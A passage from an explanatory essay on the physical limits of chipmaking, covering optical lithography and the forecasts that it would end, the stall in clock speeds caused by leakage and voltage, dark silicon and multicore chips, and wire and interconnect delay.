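| Early mirror projector | 365 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 1.6 µm |
| Early lens projector | 436 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 1.25 µm |
| Laser, lens in air, 2007 | 193 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 90 nm |
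| Laser, lens in water | 193 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 10 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet, high-NA | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 6 nm |

A larger NA also reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp. That depth is about 0.5λ/NA² on either side of perfect focus, so doubling the NA cuts it to a quarter. Levenson (1993), in *Wavefront Engineering for Photolithography*, called this the most serious limitation of printing with light. At 365 nanometres and an NA of 0.5, the image stayed sharp for 730 nanometres on either side of focus, while the resist alone was about 1,000 nanometres thick and the chip beneath it was not flat.

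### From five micrometres to a tenth

In 1975, an engineer named Herriott wrote that diffraction generally limited light to lines wider than 5 µm in practical production. Lin thinks Herriott must have meant proximity printing, in which the mask sits just above the wafer with no lens in between. Even so, proximity printing later reached 2 µm. The journal issue that carried Herriott's claim also carried a report of 0.5 µm features printed with 250-nanometre light.

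The next supposed barrier was 1 µm. *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography* (Physics Today, 1991) reports that when research on printing with synchrotron X-rays began, people expected light to reach its useful limit at about that size. By 1993, according to Levenson, memory chips with millions of features smaller than 1 µm cost as little as $5, and chips with 0.5 µm features were in full production.

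Another forecast put the limit for light at 0.5 µm. Heinz Hagmeister, who chaired the European chip research programme Jessi, later admitted that "we were absolutely wrong", in an interview quoted by Tech Monitor's *Why Oxford Instruments is much nearer the day when its synchrotron ship comes in*. By then he expected light to work down to 0.18 µm.

Moore picked the same figure in 1995, when he saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 µm, though he conceded that "some of us said this about the one micron level". This time he thought there were fundamental problems with materials, because almost everything absorbs light at the wavelengths that would be needed. MIT Technology Review's *Chips Go Nano* (1999) described a "100-nanometer barrier", below which the usual wavelengths would be too long. Some in the industry hoped to reach 90 nanometres with a new 157-nanometre laser and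 lenses of delicate calcium fluoride. As the table shows, chipmakers had passed both limits by 2007, when they were printing a 90-nanometre half-pitch with 193-nanometre light. By then lithographers had a joke law that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away, which SPIE repeats.

### The methods that were supposed to take over

X-rays with a wavelength of about 1 nanometre were long the favourite replacement. Diffraction hardly blurs the pattern at these sizes, but no practical lens can focus X-rays, so the mask has to be the same size as the chip and cast a shadow onto a wafer a few tens of micrometres away. The best source was a synchrotron, a ring of magnets in which circling electrons give off X-rays. Physics Today listed eleven rings built or under construction for X-ray lithography, seven of them in Japan. IBM had spent about $100 million on its X-ray facility.

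According to Tech Monitor, the chairman of Oxford Instruments, which had built IBM's synchrotron ring, still considered it inevitable in the mid-1990s that the industry would accept X-rays. By then, several rival synchrotron projects had collapsed, having produced very few working chips.

X-ray printing managed 100-nanometre features, but it was handicapped by its mask, which had to be the same size as the printed pattern. A lens that shrinks the pattern by a factor of four also shrinks the mask's errors. Lin calculated that the same mask-making flaws would produce a total line-width error of about 17 percent with a same-size mask, against 9 percent with one four times larger.

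Electron beams could draw even finer lines. According to *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* (Pease, 2005), researchers drew lines under 100 nanometres wide with a focused beam in 1960 and reached 10 nanometres three years later. But a single beam draws one spot at a time. At a billion spots a second, each 50 nanometres across, it would need nearly eight hours to expose the roughly 28 trillion spots in one layer of a 300-millimetre wafer. An optical machine that handles 100 wafers an hour needs 36 seconds. Using many beams at once is faster, but electrons repel one another, so the beams have to stay apart.

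In December 1998, 120 specialists met to choose a successor to light. They ranked extreme ultraviolet first, an electron-beam system called Scalpel second and X-rays third. Lucent, the company behind Scalpel, hoped to sell a machine for 100-nanometre features by 2002. In 2005, Pease reported that electron-beam and X-ray programmes had cost many millions of dollars without displacing light, and concluded that a newcomer has to be ten times better than an established technology. Electron beams did find lasting use in drawing the masks for optical machines, a task in which speed matters less.

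### How 193-nanometre light printed much smaller features

In 1987, when factories were printing a half-pitch of 0.75 µm, Lin wrote that 0.18 µm was "not impossible". The forecast was bold for the time, but Lin later called it too pessimistic. Lin had assumed that the image had to stay in focus over a depth of 650 nanometres. Manufacturers then learned to polish each layer flat before printing the next, which cut the required depth to less than 200 nanometres and made lenses with a larger NA usable.

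Engineers also brought k₁ down from 0.8 towards 0.25. One way is the phase-shifting mask, which Levenson and colleagues at IBM proposed in 1980. With an ordinary mask, light waves from two neighbouring openings spill into the dark gap between them, where they add up and brighten it. A phase-shifting mask delays the light through every second opening by half a wavelength, so the waves cancel in the gap and leave a dark line. Levenson put the typical gain in useful resolution at 50 percent. Such masks are hard to design because changing the phase at one opening can force changes across the whole pattern.

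Another way is to correct the mask for blurring in advance. Software predicts how the image will be distorted and shifts the edges on the mask until the blurred image has the right shape, even if the mask no longer looks much like the circuit. Tilting the illumination also helps, because it sends the two beams that form the image through opposite edges of the lens.

The next step was immersion, which fills the gap between lens and wafer with water. In air, NA can't exceed 1, because sin θ can't. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for this light, so it shortens the wavelength in the gap from 193 to 134 nanometres. Immersion raised the NA to 1.35, which reduced the smallest possible half-pitch from 52 nanometres to 36. TSMC made working circuits this way in 2004, and by 2007 it was running hundreds of wafers a day through immersion machines for its 45-nanometre generation.

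All of these improvements obey the formula. The diffraction limit, λ/2NA, is the smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. It is about 69 nanometres for 193-nanometre light and the best lenses, but the lines themselves can be half as wide, or narrower still if the gaps are wider. Markov treats the limit as one that engineers broke because chipmakers used that light for features of 65 nanometres and smaller, but this compares the width of features with a limit on their spacing. Node names such as "22 nm" don't show that the limit was broken either, since they no longer match any measured length.

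Double patterning made the formula a limit on each exposure rather than on the finished pattern. Suppose a chip needs lines 40 nanometres apart, a half-pitch of 20. One mask carries the odd-numbered lines and another the even-numbered ones, so the lines on each mask are 80 nanometres apart and the half-pitch is 40, which a single exposure can print. The factory prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again and prints the second set in the gaps. The finished pattern is twice as fine as either exposure, and more masks can make it finer still.

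In 2008, SPIE put the limit for 193-nanometre light at about 37 nanometres and described double patterning as the way past it. The limit held for a single exposure, but chipmakers got past it with double patterning. This added steps and, by Lin's estimate, nearly doubled the cost of lithography. The second pattern also has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres.

### Extreme ultraviolet arrived late

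Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth that of 193-nanometre light. The overview *EUV Lithography* reports that Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT first demonstrated printing with such light in 1986, at a resolution of 4,000 nanometres, and that AT&T reached 50 nanometres in 1990. The method was then called soft-X-ray projection lithography. Those who had backed X-rays were wrong about shadow printing, but a form of X-ray printing eventually took over the finest layers.

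Supporters of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography expected it to enter mass production much sooner than it did. Early work aimed at features of around 100 nanometres, and in 1999 a consortium led by Intel, AMD and Motorola planned to have a prototype that autumn. A few years later, when most machines still used 248-nanometre light, the technology journalist Hank Hogan reported that the most advanced ones were expected to use EUV by the end of the decade. EUV entered mass production in 2019, about nine years later than that forecast.

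Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror needs 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers and reflects at most about 70 percent of the light. After nine reflections, only about 4 percent is left (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04), and other losses reduce that to about 0.1 percent. In 2007, Lin estimated that printing 100 wafers an hour with acceptably smooth lines would take a light source of more than 800 watts. Masks also had to be flat to within 46 nanometres, but the best existing ones were flat only to within 500.

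A panellist at one industry meeting admitted that every earlier search for a new exposure technology had begun with a suitable light source, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Lithography's future*. Lars Liebmann of IBM, who had spent years on X-ray lithography, considered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography less advanced than X-ray lithography had been when that effort failed, SemiWiki reported. Pease called the pursuit of EUV irrational and saw no prospect of anything replacing ordinary optical lithography within ten years. That forecast held, but EUV reached the market four years after the ten-year period ended. VerWey (2024) writes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of today's most advanced AI chips depend on EUV. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier.

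ASML's newest machines, called high-NA, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. ASML (2026) announced in September that Intel was using them in volume production for selected layers of some Panther Lake processors, and that the machines had processed more than a million wafers, including those for testing and research. Each machine costs roughly $350 million, according to Futurum's *Will Intel Foundry's High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* (2026). That is about thirty times what Moore expected a production tool to cost in the late 1990s. An exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as on an older EUV machine, so counting exposure costs alone, high-NA saves money only where it replaces three or more ordinary exposures. TSMC is staying with the older machines and multiple patterning for now.

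Hutcheson (2026) reported in *The Chip Insider* in March that people at the field's main conference were asking whether EUV was the last wavelength, and wrote that if it was, Moore's law would effectively be over. Recent history counts against that inference, because chipmakers had no wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres in mass production until 2019 and still printed finer patterns. Somewhat finer patterns are also still possible at EUV's wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML has proposed a machine with an NA of 0.75 for the early 2030s, which would lower the minimum half-pitch to 4.5 nanometres. In a vacuum the NA can't exceed 1, so a single exposure at this wavelength cannot print a half-pitch below about 3.4 nanometres.

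## Why did clock speeds stop rising, and who saw it coming?

Lithography kept producing smaller transistors after 2004, but shrinking them no longer raised clock speeds much. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), clock speeds doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002. In November 2004 Intel released a Xeon server processor that ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.8 billion cycles a second. Nearly ten years later, standard commercial processors had not doubled that speed.

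Clock speeds have still not returned to their earlier pace of growth. The fastest desktop chips in Intel's and AMD's current ranges both peak at 5.7 GHz, according to Wccftech's *Rumor Claims Intel Coyote Cove P-Cores For Nova Lake CPUs Have Higher*, though Intel's older 14th generation went slightly above 6 GHz. AMD's desktop chips have stayed at 5.7 GHz since 2022, and in December 2026 TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reported a leak that the next ones might exceed 6 GHz. Clock speeds have therefore risen about 50 or 60 percent since 2004, while at the earlier pace a 50 percent gain took less than a year.

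### Why voltage stopped falling

The power that a chip uses for switching is

P = αCV²f

where C is the capacitance of its transistors and wires, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in an average cycle. A faster clock raises power in proportion. A lower voltage reduces it by the square, so for a long time falling voltages paid for part of the rise in speed.

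Iwai reported that clock frequency rose a thousandfold from 1970 to 2000. That was ten times what Dennard's rules would give for that much shrinking, which helps explain why power per chip grew so much. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, traced the supply voltage generation by generation. After chipmakers gave up 5 volts in the mid-1990s, the voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, through the 130-nanometre generation. After that it fell slowly or not at all.

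With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors increases the heat per unit area. Each generation fits about twice as many transistors into a given area, and each transistor has 0.7 times the capacitance. If the clock speeds up by the usual factor of 1.43, the heat per unit area doubles (2.04 × 0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 2). Even if the clock speed stays the same, the heat per unit area rises by 43 percent.

The voltage got stuck because of how a transistor turns off. An energy barrier then separates the electrons in the source from the channel, but a few electrons have enough thermal energy to get over it. The share that can clear a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). A change of V in the gate voltage moves the top of the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so it changes the leakage by a factor of at most e^(qV/kT). For a factor of ten, qV/kT must equal ln 10, which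 gives

V = ln 10 × kT/q ≈ 2.3 × 26 millivolts ≈ 60 millivolts

at room temperature. At 80 °C, which is closer to the temperature of a busy chip, it is 70 millivolts. Real transistors need slightly more, because part of the gate's influence goes into the silicon below the channel.

The transistor's size does not appear in this formula, so shrinking a transistor does not make it turn off more sharply. Every 60 millivolts that designers take off the threshold voltage multiplies the leakage by ten. Iwai gives the example of lowering the threshold from 300 to 100 millivolts. That is 3.3 steps of 60 millivolts, so leakage rises about 2,000-fold. A chip that had wasted a tenth of a watt this way would waste about 200 watts.

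Designers could instead leave the threshold alone and lower only the supply voltage, but that slows the transistors. A transistor's current depends roughly on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1.2 to 0.6 volts reduces the energy of each switch to a quarter, but the current falls to a third. The transistor has half as much charge to move with a third of the current, so switching takes 1.5 times as long.

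Horowitz and colleagues looked for the combination of the two voltages that used the least power. They report that at this setting, leakage uses about 30 percent as much power as switching. Chipmakers therefore deliberately accepted a good deal of leakage, because removing it would have required a higher supply voltage and more power overall. Once a design reaches this setting, further shrinking doesn't change the best voltages much.

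### The 10 gigahertz forecast

The industry's forecasters expected the voltage to keep falling. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, presented the tables of the 2001 roadmap, whose design group Kahng chaired. For high-performance processors they include these values (the last column is the leakage for each micrometre of a transistor's width):

| Year | Clock (GHz) | Supply (V) | Threshold (V) | Leakage (µA) |
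|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 0.003 | 10 |

The clock forecast was nearly right for 2004 but badly wrong after that. Markov recalls a consensus that processors of the 45-nanometre generation would run at 10 GHz, but they ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

The leakage column shows that the contributors knew about the problem. They projected that leakage would increase a thousandfold, about what the 60-millivolt rule gives for such a fall in the threshold. In their projections, a switched-off transistor in 2016 would pass about 1/150 as much current as one that was on, compared with less than 1/90,000 in 2001. They hoped to manage this by using the leakiest transistors only where speed mattered most and shutting down idle parts of the chip.

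Chipmakers did not follow them. The roadmap's 2008 update put the voltage at 0.9 volts instead of 0.4. Each switch takes five times as much energy at the higher voltage, so the 28.8 GHz chip would have produced about five times as much switching heat. The update still projected that the clock speed within a processor core would rise 8 percent a year, to 6.3 GHz in 2011. Iwai doubted that it could keep rising at that rate.

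In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, went further than the roadmap and predicted 30 GHz and 10 billion transistors by 2010. The 30 GHz figure was below the trend, though it looks reckless now. Doubling every 18 months from the roadmap's 2.3 GHz for 2002 would have led to more than 90 GHz by 2010.

Faster transistors accounted for only about half of the earlier gains in clock speed. Kahng explained that the clock had doubled each generation because transistors became 1.4 times faster and designers cut the logic steps in each cycle by a factor of 1.4. They cut the steps by pipelining, which splits the work on an instruction into more, shorter stages. But each stage takes time to pass on its result, and Kahng put the practical minimum for a cycle at about 14 to 16 times the delay of a simple logic gate. Growth in clock speed would therefore have slowed even if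 heat had not been a problem, and Kahng warned in his slides that the clock would no longer double each generation.

In 2004, Intel cancelled two single-core processors, the Pentium "Tejas" and the Xeon "Jayhawk", and planned to move most or all of its range to chips with two cores by 2005, as the InternetNews report *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* confirmed. A core is a complete processor, and a multicore chip has several. According to Markov, Intel gave up a 4 GHz project that year because its power density would have required awkward cooling.

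Intel denied this at the time. A company spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with the decision and that dual-core chips made more business sense. Reports had said the cancelled chips used even more power than Prescott, Intel's newest Pentium. Gordon Haff, an analyst quoted by InternetNews, thought Intel could probably have solved its heat problems but had found a better option. That is plausible, since clocks did eventually pass 4 GHz. But no rival sold 10 GHz chips either, which would be strange if the only obstacle had been Intel's strategy.

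### Who saw it coming?

Dennard and colleagues identified the cause in 1974, in the paper that set out their rules for shrinking transistors. Below the threshold, they wrote, a transistor's behaviour "does not scale as desired." They considered cooling the chip, because the 60-millivolt figure is proportional to temperature. Their fivefold shrink would have required running it at about −210 °C, and they pointed out that cold silicon conducts much better, which would have upset their other rules. They were worried about memory chips, which lose data when charge leaks away, and did not say when leakage would become a problem for processors.

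Davari (1995), writing with Dennard and their IBM colleague Ghavam Shahidi, came much closer to a forecast. They looked ten years ahead, to almost exactly when clock speeds stalled. They expected speed to rise about sevenfold as transistors shrank from 0.6 µm to under 0.1 µm and the supply voltage fell from 5 volts to 1. In a version optimised for speed, they expected power density to quadruple. They also warned that lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage would make standby power rise substantially relative to active power, forcing designers to give up some performance or change their methods.

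Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, gave a similar warning in 1999. At a conference, he showed a chart comparing the power density of processors with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. Gelsinger, also at Intel, made his 30 GHz forecast three years later. Jan Rabaey's textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* warned in both its 1995 and 2003 editions that power was becoming the dominant concern and that this time no new technology seemed likely to help soon.

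Rabaey's "this time" refers to an earlier crisis. In the 1970s, chipmakers used nMOS circuits, in which current flows even when nothing is switching. By the 1980s, these chips were using more than 10 watts each. The industry switched to CMOS, which cut the power of a similar processor about tenfold. Horowitz and colleagues explain that this saving let the supply stay at 5 volts for four more generations. Engineers who remembered the switch had some reason to expect that another new technology would solve the power problem again.

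The problem was therefore well known, although its outcome was still unclear. The 2001 roadmap listed two kinds of leakage as obstacles, current tunnelling through the gate insulator and current passing over the barrier in the channel. Hafnium-based insulators dealt with the first in 2007, because it depended on the material. The second depends on temperature and the charge of an electron, which a new insulator cannot change. Fins and other shapes that give the gate better control bring a transistor closer to the 60-millivolt limit, but not below it. That limit assumes that electrons cross the barrier by heat. Markov describes tunnelling transistors, which work differently, but processors still use the ordinary kind.

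None of these people predicted that clock speeds would almost stop rising. Davari and colleagues expected a trade-off, and Kahng expected slower growth. The roadmap's contributors also foresaw part of the solution. Kahng's slides describe processors with several cores, each running at a lower frequency and voltage to save power.

### Several cores instead of a faster one

Increasing a transistor's speed takes much more energy near the top of its range. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a simple 90-nanometre circuit needs about 60 times as much extra energy for a small increase in speed at a supply of 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Two units running at half speed can therefore do the same work as one at full speed using less energy, if the work can be divided.

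Large cores had also become a poor use of transistors. Under Pollack's rule, a core's performance grows only with the square root of its area. Doubling a core's area therefore makes it about 1.4 times faster, while using the same extra area for a second core can double the amount of work done.

The difficulty is dividing the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up on N cores when a share s of a program has to run one step after another:

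speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

| Serial share | 16 cores | 64 cores | 256 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 39 | 72 | 100 |
| 5% | 9 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

If 5 percent of a program's work is serial, going from 64 to 256 cores takes four times as many transistors but makes the program less than 25 percent faster. Hennessy (2020) argued that the energy a chip uses grows with its number of active cores, so performance has to grow with that number too, and Amdahl's law makes such growth very unlikely for most programs.

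Gustafson's law gives the speed-up for a problem that grows with the number of cores. John Gustafson observed that people with a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. If a job on N cores spends a share s of its time on serial work, one core would take s + (1 − s)N times as long, so that is the speed-up. With 5 percent serial work and 64 cores, the speed-up is 61, compared with 15 in the table.

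The two laws agree when s is defined the same way in both. In Gustafson's example, the serial work takes 5 percent of the time on 64 cores but would take less than 0.1 percent of the time on a single core, and putting that smaller share into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 61. The speedup depends on whether the parallel part of a task grows with the machine while the serial part stays small. This happens when a weather simulation is made bigger, but not when a computer opens a document.

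Single-core performance began improving much more slowly. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on processor design, tracked it with a common set of test programs. It rose by over 50 percent a year from about 1985 to the early 2000s, according to a post by Cadence, a chip-design software company. Later editions of the textbook give annual gains of 23 percent from 2003 to 2011, 12 percent from 2011 to 2015 and about 3.5 percent after that. Performance doubles in under two years at 50 percent annual growth, but takes about twenty years at 3.5 percent.

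The clock-speed limit therefore held, but its effect depended on the task. Better processor designs made up for only part of the loss of rising clock speeds when work had to run step by step. Computers kept getting faster at work that could be split up because they gained more cores.

### Would most of the chip go dark?

Around 2011 several researchers argued that multicore chips would soon run into the same problem. If the heat from a fixed area rises by 43 percent per generation at constant voltage and clock speed, a chip with a fixed power budget can run only 70 percent as much of its area each generation, which leaves about 17 percent after five generations. The part that has to stay off is called dark silicon. A Cadence post reports a similar forecast, that 80 percent of a chip would be unusable by 5 nanometres on the power budget of a 28-nanometre chip. Markov cites a prediction that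 dark silicon would soon reach 99 percent.

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) made the most detailed forecast in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*. They used data on 152 real processors to find the best available trade-offs between a core's speed, size and power. They then projected these trade-offs from 45 to 8 nanometres and, for each of twelve parallel test programs, added cores one at a time to a hypothetical chip. They stopped when the cores reached 125 watts or 111 square millimetres, or when doubling their number would have improved performance by less than 10 percent. They counted any leftover area as dark.

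Under the roadmap's projections, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. Average performance would rise 7.9-fold by 2024, compared with 32-fold if it had doubled every generation. The paper calls this "a nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between 32 and 7.9, and performance would fall short by a factor of about four. Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser in an interview that, on more cautious assumptions, the gain over ten years would be only 3.7-fold, or 14 percent a year.

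Even this pessimistic paper overestimated how much clock speeds would rise. Under the roadmap's projections, a 3.06 GHz core would have reached 11.78 GHz at 8 nanometres. The cautious projection, a total increase of 34 percent, was much closer to what happened.

The exact percentages in the forecasts can't be tested, because "dark" has no fixed meaning that anyone could measure on a finished chip. The forecasts also cover only the cores, not the memory and other circuits, and assume that power and area stay fixed. Designers can slow all the cores down a little, which engineers call dim silicon, and this often gets more done than running some at full speed and switching off the rest. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) objected to the forecasts within months, in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*.

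The wider claim that multicore chips were finished has failed. Markov reports that executives at Microsoft and IBM had declared the multicore era over, and a 2011 model by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the best number of conventional cores would typically stay under 64. In July 2026 AMD launched server processors with up to 256 cores, 203 billion transistors and peak clocks above 5 GHz (Mujtaba 2026, *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*). These processors don't refute the 2011 model, which allowed only the power and core area of a four-core chip from 2008. Within those constraints, the power limit probably held. Manufacturers got around it by building larger processors, cooling them better and selling them to customers with enough parallel work to use all the cores.

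### Why graphics processors and AI lost less

Graphics processors have thousands of small, relatively slow arithmetic units instead of a few fast cores. The 2011 study projected that chips modelled on them would gain only 2.7-fold on average by 8 nanometres, much less than conventional chips. Many of the test programs had too much serial work, or too few independent tasks, to keep so many units busy. But the gains depended heavily on the software. The best program gained 47-fold on conventional cores, and almost perfectly parallel work gained 59-fold in a simpler calculation that ignored delays in reaching memory. Both figures assume the roadmap's generous clock speeds.

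AI software suits such chips unusually well because most of its work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns produces 100 million results, and the chip can calculate each without waiting for any other. Developers have also used additional computing power to train larger models on more data, which is the situation Gustafson's law describes. They had little need for a faster clock, so they could rely on slower units that use less energy per operation.

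AI chips also benefit from specialisation. A general-purpose core uses much of its energy to fetch instructions and determine what to do next, whereas a circuit built for one kind of calculation can skip most of that work. Markov cites special-purpose chips that sped up simulations of biological molecules 100-fold and made video decoding 500 times more efficient. The 2011 model left such circuits out, as its creators acknowledged. Esmaeilzadeh named two promising ways forward, which were specialisation and accepting less exact arithmetic in return for speed and lower energy use. AI chips do both, with dedicated matrix circuits and low-precision numbers.

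Specialisation also makes dark silicon useful. At an industry discussion that Cadence described, chip architects agreed that part of a chip would always be dark and that designs for particular tasks were the future. A phone chip can have separate circuits for video, photographs and speech, and switch on only the ones a task requires.

AI training still has serial parts. Each training step starts from the previous step's result, and within a step the model's layers must run in order. Between these stages, the arithmetic units exchange results with one another and with memory, and having thousands of units does not help one that is waiting for data.

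## Did wires and memory become the limit, as was warned?

An arithmetic unit gets its data over wires, either from another part of the chip or from memory. In the 1990s, chip engineers warned that wires would become the main obstacle to faster chips, and computer scientists gave a similar warning about memory. Both groups had noticed that arithmetic was speeding up much more quickly than the delivery of data.

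### Why thinner wires are slower

To send a signal, a transistor has to charge the wire's capacitance through the wire's resistance. If a wire has resistance r and capacitance c per millimetre, a wire of length L has a total resistance of rL and a total capacitance of cL, and the delay is about

delay = ½ × rL × cL = ½rcL²

Shrinking a wire's width and height to 0.7 of their former size halves its cross-section, which doubles r. The value of c hardly changes, because the wire is smaller but closer to its neighbours. If the wire also shrinks in length by the same factor, L² halves and the delay stays the same. If the wire still crosses the whole chip, its delay doubles, while transistors become 1.43 times faster. Measured in transistor delays, that wire's delay nearly triples.

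The National Academies appendix compares older chips with 1 µm features to newer ones with 0.1 µm features. On the older chip, a signal crosses a millimetre of aluminium wire in about 1 picosecond (a trillionth of a second), a tenth of the time a transistor takes to switch. On the newer chip, the wire has a hundredth of the cross-section and the signal takes 100 picoseconds, at least ten times as long as a transistor takes to switch. Charging that wire takes about 1,200 times as much energy as switching the smallest transistor.

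In *Interconnect scaling*, Intel engineer Bohr (1995) called wiring "the real limiter" of high-performance chips. He calculated that making wires taller would help only until they were about twice as tall as wide. He predicted that adding layers of wiring would reach practical limits "in just a few generations". After that, chips would need new metals, new insulators and better circuit design.

Some of the alarm came from a misleading comparison. Ho, Mai and Horowitz (2001), in *The Future of Wires*, pointed out that a popular graph from the industry's 1997 roadmap compared the delay of single transistors driving no load with that of fixed-length wires. Most wires on a chip are short and shrink with the circuit. Ho and colleagues projected that the delay of these wires would roughly keep pace with that of logic gates, or at worst fall behind fourfold over six generations. Only long wires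 had a severe problem, because their delay relative to gates doubled every generation. Horowitz had said in a 2000 talk that wires were not getting worse, but were not getting better either.

### Copper, extra layers and repeaters

Chipmakers first replaced aluminium wires with copper ones, which have about a third less resistivity, according to Ho and colleagues. Each generation of shrinking doubles the resistance per millimetre, so the switch made up for a little over half a generation. Copper also needs a barrier layer to stop it leaking into the insulator, and the barrier was 17 nanometres thick at the time. Barriers on both sides take up 15 percent of the width of a 225-nanometre wire, but would take up about half of a 70-nanometre one.

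Better insulators were a bigger disappointment. A wire's capacitance is proportional to the dielectric constant k of the material around it, so a lower k makes wires faster. In the more optimistic projections that Ho and colleagues considered, close to those of the 1997 roadmap, k fell from silicon dioxide's 3.9 to 1.4, not far above a vacuum's 1. This would have cut wire delay by nearly two-thirds. The 1999 roadmap was already less ambitious. A solid with a k of 1.4 must be mostly empty pores, which makes it fragile, and the insulators in mass-produced chips never came near that figure.

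By 2001, the roadmap's contributors no longer expected new materials to be enough in the long term. In the wiring chapter, which is on the Semiconductor Industry Association's website, they looked instead to optical links, radio links or vertically stacked circuits.

Extra layers of wiring helped for longer than Bohr expected. Ho and colleagues started from a process with six layers, and Markov reported as many as 16 in 2014. The spacing between wires was 32 times larger in the coarsest layer than in the finest. Thin wires near the transistors make short connections, and thick ones at the top carry signals across the chip. According to Semiconductor Digest, designers kept some of these upper wires almost unchanged from one generation to the next so that their resistance did not rise.

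For long wires, designers also used repeaters, which are small amplifiers placed along the wire. Delay grows with the square of length, so a tenth of a wire has a hundredth of the delay, and ten such pieces in a row take a tenth as long as the unbroken wire, plus the repeaters' own delay. Design & Reuse's *SoC interconnect crisis* reported that Meindl predicted repeaters could reduce the wiring layers needed in future chips from 80 to about 10. The 16 layers of 2014 were much closer to 10 than to 80.

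With repeaters, signals take about the same time to travel a millimetre in every generation. Ho and colleagues estimated 55 picoseconds for 180-nanometre technology and 80 for 35-nanometre technology. At 80 picoseconds per millimetre, a signal takes 800 picoseconds to cross a 10-millimetre chip, or four cycles of a 5 GHz clock. Designers can divide the journey into stages so that a long wire doesn't slow the clock, but the data still take several cycles to arrive. Ho and colleagues therefore expected chips to become collections of smaller processors connected by a network. Manufacturers did move to multicore chips a few years later, although heat was the more urgent reason.

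Repeaters use a lot of area and energy. Markov reports that they made up 50 to 80 percent of the gates in high-performance chips, and that wires and repeaters used 30 to 60 percent of the energy. Wires therefore contributed to the stall in clock speeds mainly by adding heat. Bohr was right that wiring would restrict designers and that new materials would be necessary, but the claim that wiring was the real limiter had no threshold or date, so nobody can judge whether it was correct.

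Some limits on wires are harder to avoid. Markov cites two from *Interconnect Limits on Gigascale Integration (GSI) in the 21st Century*, a 2001 survey by Davis, Meindl and colleagues. In very thin wires, electrons scatter off the rough edges, which raises the resistance further. And no link can carry a signal faster than light, which travels only 6 centimetres during one cycle at 5 GHz.

A more recent response is to move the wires that supply power to the back of the chip. These wires traditionally share the layers above the transistors with the signal wires, and they need to be thick to avoid losing voltage. Moving them shortens their path and leaves more room for the signal wires. Intel uses this method in its Panther Lake processors.

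### How much data can a cable carry?

Links between chips and between machines have a similar problem. Miller and Ozaktas (1997), in *Limit to the Bit-Rate Capacity of Electrical Interconnects from the Aspect Ratio*, showed that the capacity of a simple electrical link depends almost entirely on its proportions:

B ≈ B₀A/l²

where B is the number of bits per second, A is the total cross-section of the wiring, l is its length and B₀ is about 10¹⁵ for ordinary cables and 10¹⁶ for small wires on a chip. The reason is the same as for wires on a chip. Resistance is proportional to l/A and capacitance to l, so the time a line takes to respond is proportional to l²/A. If pulses follow one another faster than that, they blur together.

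Miller and Ozaktas gave the example of a computer cabinet connected by cables with a length l of 10 metres and a total cross-section A of 0.1 square metres. A/l² is then 1/1,000, and the cabinet can send or receive about 1 terabit (a trillion bits) a second. Replacing thick cables with more thin ones makes no difference if the total cross-section stays the same. Shrinking the whole machine doesn't help either, because A and l² shrink in proportion. They expected the limit to cause trouble as machines approached capacities between 10 gigabits and 1 terabit a second.

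The limit applies to plain on-or-off pulses, each lasting about as long as the line takes to respond, with no amplifiers along the way. Miller and Ozaktas stated these assumptions and listed ways around them. One is equalisation, in which a circuit compensates for the cable weakening high frequencies more than low ones. This raises B₀ to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ but leaves a weaker signal. Another is to use several voltage levels instead of two, so that each pulse carries more than one bit. They expected diminishing returns from such methods. For example, making the receiver sensitive enough to read a signal at a hundredth of its original voltage instead of a tenth only quadruples the capacity.

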